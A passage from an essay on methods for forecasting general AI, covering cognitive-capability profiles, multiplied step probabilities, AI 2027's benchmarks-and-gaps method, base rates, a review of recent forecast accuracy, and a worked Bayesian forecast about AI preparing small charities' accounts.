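With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati, who used a total of 58% for GPT-5, got 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Averaging over p from −1 to 1 gave 24%.

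These numbers make the weakness visible, but the stricter score depends mainly on one domain and on an arbitrary choice about how to treat a zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. Raising the memory storage score from zero to 30% would lift the geometric mean to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by three points. Fourati also observed that 24% was close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test, but two percentages on different scales can easily be close by chance.

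The 57% is also old. In August 2026 the project's page still listed only the two models Hendrycks and colleagues originally scored, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses those scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it ran inside software that lets it act as an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues would call some of that improvement a "capability contortion", in which a strength such as a long context covers for a missing ability. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe a mind. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a job will get done should count a workaround as long as it works, and ask how long the job can get before the workaround fails.

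Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the profile to make a forecast. For each domain where GPT-5 lost points, they asked whether closing the gap would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the transformer. For example, models had risen from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months on one test of spatial reasoning, against 88.9% for people, so they expected ordinary engineering to close the gap. Only learning continually from experience seemed to need a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

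A score above 95% would rule out a zero in any domain, since no domain could fall below half marks. But the forecast covers only the ten scores, not whether a system with those scores can finish a month's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure doesn't directly predict automation.

The names of the domains can also mislead. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on working memory in an adapted IQ test, and below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. Yet GPT-5 got only 4 out of 10 for working memory in the table above, probably because the IQ test mostly uses numbers and letters, while Hendrycks and colleagues give six of their ten points for remembering sounds and images.

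### Profiles with people and jobs in them

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares AI systems with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It lists eight basic faculties, such as attention and learning, and two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each require several others at once. The composites therefore test, to a limited extent, whether a system can combine its abilities.

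Under the framework, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would show that it can match at least half the sample. Few people would meet that standard themselves, about one in a thousand if the ten abilities were independent and about one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. No real system has a published profile yet. The paper plots three hypothetical ones because good tests are missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Google launched a hackathon in March 2026 to get more tests built. The framework also requires separate end-to-end tests.

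Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, include the demands of the job in the comparison. In their example, a coach who knows that a high jumper can clear two metres can predict that she will fail at three, whereas her 85% success rate over past attempts would be little help in predicting the next one. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees how important each capability was in their work.

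Ideally, Prunty and colleagues would have measured the level of each capability that a task demands. That was impractical for most jobs, so they used each capability's importance instead. As a result, a system can get a good suitability score while falling short on a capability essential to the job. They accept this limitation and offer the scores as a way to choose what to pilot.

### Multiplying the required steps

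A different approach is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten steps in software, hardware and society and gave each a probability of happening by 2043. The estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and their product was 0.4%.

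Slightly underestimating the probability of every step makes the forecast much too low, because the errors multiply. Ten steps with a product of 0.4% have a geometric mean probability of about 58%. If the mean were 68%, the product would be 2%, and if it were 80%, the product would be nearly 11%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the common objection that the steps are correlated by estimating each step on the condition that the earlier ones had succeeded. This makes the multiplication valid, but it also makes the estimates very hard to produce. To judge the hardware steps, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms, where AI may be designing chips and investors may be investing heavily in factories. If two steps each look 50% likely today, but success at the first would raise the second to 90%, the chance of both is 45%. A forecaster who forgot to raise the second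 estimate would say 25%.

Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican primaries shows the danger of estimating later stages without accounting for success in earlier ones. In August 2015 he divided Donald Trump's path to the nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. A single result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chance at each of the last three should have been higher than 50%.

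Another objection is that anyone can lengthen the list of steps. Someone might give a step a 50% chance, then divide it into ten smaller steps that each seem 90% likely, which multiply to 35%. Dividing a step doesn't make it harder, so the estimates can't all be right. A simple check is to estimate the whole step directly and compare the result with the product.

Multiplying the components' probabilities also leaves out alternative routes. If there are two independent ways to provide a component and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%, but a list that includes only one of them will give 30%. This matters a lot in AI, where the successful route has often been missing from earlier lists, as when language models replaced hand-built rules.

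The 0.4% estimate is so low partly because the target is demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that neither superhuman but expensive AGI nor cheap AGI with uneven abilities would qualify. People who quote 0.4% as the chance of general AI therefore misread the forecast, which is for something harder to achieve. The list is still a useful inventory of obstacles, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend it partly for imagining futures in which AI progresses a lot but falls short of the target.

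### Adding time for each gap

In April 2025, the AI 2027 project published a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. One of its supporting forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but about 30 times faster and far more cheaply. The estimate is based partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend and partly on a method called benchmarks-and-gaps.

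That method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used a fitted curve to estimate that models would match the best people on it in 2026. They then listed the gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the real job, and estimated how many months it would take to close each one at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The median estimates are below.

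| Difference from the benchmark | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied and only vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
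| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

A simulation draws a length for every gap, adds them, and shortens the total because AI should speed up its own development. The gap lengths are positively correlated, which makes very early and very late arrivals both more likely than they would be with independent draws. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After criticism of the model, Lifland's median moved to 2030 within a month, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

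The method's best feature is that each milestone includes the previous ones. A system that handles huge codebases only on short tasks doesn't pass the second milestone. The sequence therefore describes a single system getting closer to doing a whole job. This avoids the flaw in most component arguments, which infer that one system can have all the abilities because each has been demonstrated separately.

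Its weakness is in the estimates of how long each gap will take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic had decent data for time horizons and for cost and speed, but say they estimated the rest much less rigorously. The forecasters' median times for closing the gap to working without supplied tests differ by a factor of six. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account, describes the starting point as a system that writes about 500 lines of code in a controlled environment, which is far from a company's production code.

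*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who argues that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover new gaps after the listed ones have closed. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but concedes that people once thought solving chess would require general AI. The row for anything overlooked is a sensible response, but its time estimate is a guess about things that nobody has thought of.

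The project has since revised its methods. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* combines three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, using weights each author chooses, and adds a simpler model based on how much AI speeds up researchers. It also estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. If that ratio held, the superhuman coder that the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. The ratio may well not hold, because events in the scenario speed up.

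### Starting from a base rate

All these methods examine AI itself. A forecaster can also use a base rate, the share of similar claims that have come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

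That is a decent starting point for a specific claim about AI in the coming year that an informed person thinks likely enough to publish, but not for general AI within a year, which is a far bigger claim than most on the list. The weapons programmes that reached their final tests with mature parts offer another starting point, somewhere between 50% and 75%, but their engineers had spent years designing the parts to fit together. A base rate is useful only to the extent that its cases resemble the one being forecast. Forecasters can disagree in good faith about which cases do, so using two base rates and reporting both results is better than defending one.

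### How recent forecasts have fared

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The superforecasters in the table are people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
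| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

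Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were above average. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-class problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters could do well a year ahead on a familiar benchmark, so it is a little strong to say that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clear miss was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

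Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting mistakes, both about how quickly a measured ability improves. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

This suggests that forecasters erred mainly in judging components. The worst forecasts were about mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Forecasts about results that require AI to fit into real work were closer. The forecast share of tasks done with AI was under two percentage points too low, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But those outcomes also depend on managers, customers and laws, so they measure integration only roughly. There are also few precise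 forecasts about whole jobs to score.

Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games require several abilities together. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Within about six months, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves. A forecaster who had seen the spring scores and predicted that closing the gap would take years would have been badly wrong. ARC Prize warns, however, against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

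A forecast has to state which success rate it means, because the length of job a model can complete depends on how reliably it must succeed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that models can often complete software jobs that would take people months, if the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it expects the length to be more like hours or days.

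### A worked forecast

All these methods are easier to use when the claim is small enough to check. One example is the claim that by 31 December 2027, an AI system on general sale will prepare the yearly accounts of at least eight out of ten small charities, and an independent examiner will accept them without changes. The example's facts and numbers are invented unless a source is named.

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies the whole job. For example, a forecast about preparing accounts might specify that the system receives a year of bank statements, a box of scanned receipts and last year's accounts, and that it may email the treasurer but nobody may correct its work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets a good example by predicting that AI will play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only generic supporting software. In each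 of five areas, it picks an easier task with an 80% chance of success and a harder one with a 20% chance, so readers can also check the percentages.

**List the abilities and check how each was demonstrated.** The third column is where most of the optimism disappears.

| Ability | Demonstration | How the job differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading receipts | 99% of printed receipts correct | A third are faded or handwritten |
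| Applying accounting rules | Passed a professional exam | Exam questions include all the facts |
| Asking for missing information | Good questions in short chats | The treasurer replies after nine days, and only to half |
| Producing the accounts | Correct from a clean ledger | The system has to build the ledger itself |

**Untested connections.** Nobody has tested what happens when a misread receipt enters the ledger, though the system can catch the error if the total no longer matches the bank statement. There is no such check while the system waits for the treasurer. It might guess that a £400 payment was for rent, fail to record that this was a guess, and present the result as settled. Matching the new categories to those in last year's accounts is another weak point.

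**Choosing a base rate.** One candidate is the State of AI Report's 48%. A lower one is about 16%, the share of whole freelance projects completed by the best agent with a published score. But that share has been rising quickly, and bookkeeping is easier to check than most of those projects. The forecaster chooses 30% and keeps 15% and 48% as alternatives.

The forecaster gives the four demonstrations a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2, because they are related and a good new model would probably pass them whether or not the claim came true. The forecaster then runs a pilot on five charities, and the examiner accepts two sets of accounts. Before the pilot, the forecaster had written down that a result of two or more had a 50% chance if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 (30%) by both ratios gives odds of about 1.29, or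 56%. Starting from 15% gives 35%, and starting from 48% gives 73%. Reporting that range is fairer than reporting 56% alone, and the range shows that the choice of base rate matters more here than all four demonstrations.

The forecaster writes down the chances now and plans to repeat the pilot in six months with a newer model and five new charities. The results could change the estimate.

| Accounts accepted | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate |
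|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| 2 or 3 | 45% | 40% | 59% |
| 0 or 1 | 15% | 50% | 28% |

A later pilot with the same result as the first would barely change the estimate, because the model should have improved by then. The reasons for the failures matter as well as their number. If all three rejected sets in the first pilot failed on handwritten receipts, a better image reader might fix them all, and the forecaster should raise the estimate above 56%. If one failed on a receipt, one on a forgotten guess and one on mismatched categories, the system probably has other faults that five charities were too few to reveal.
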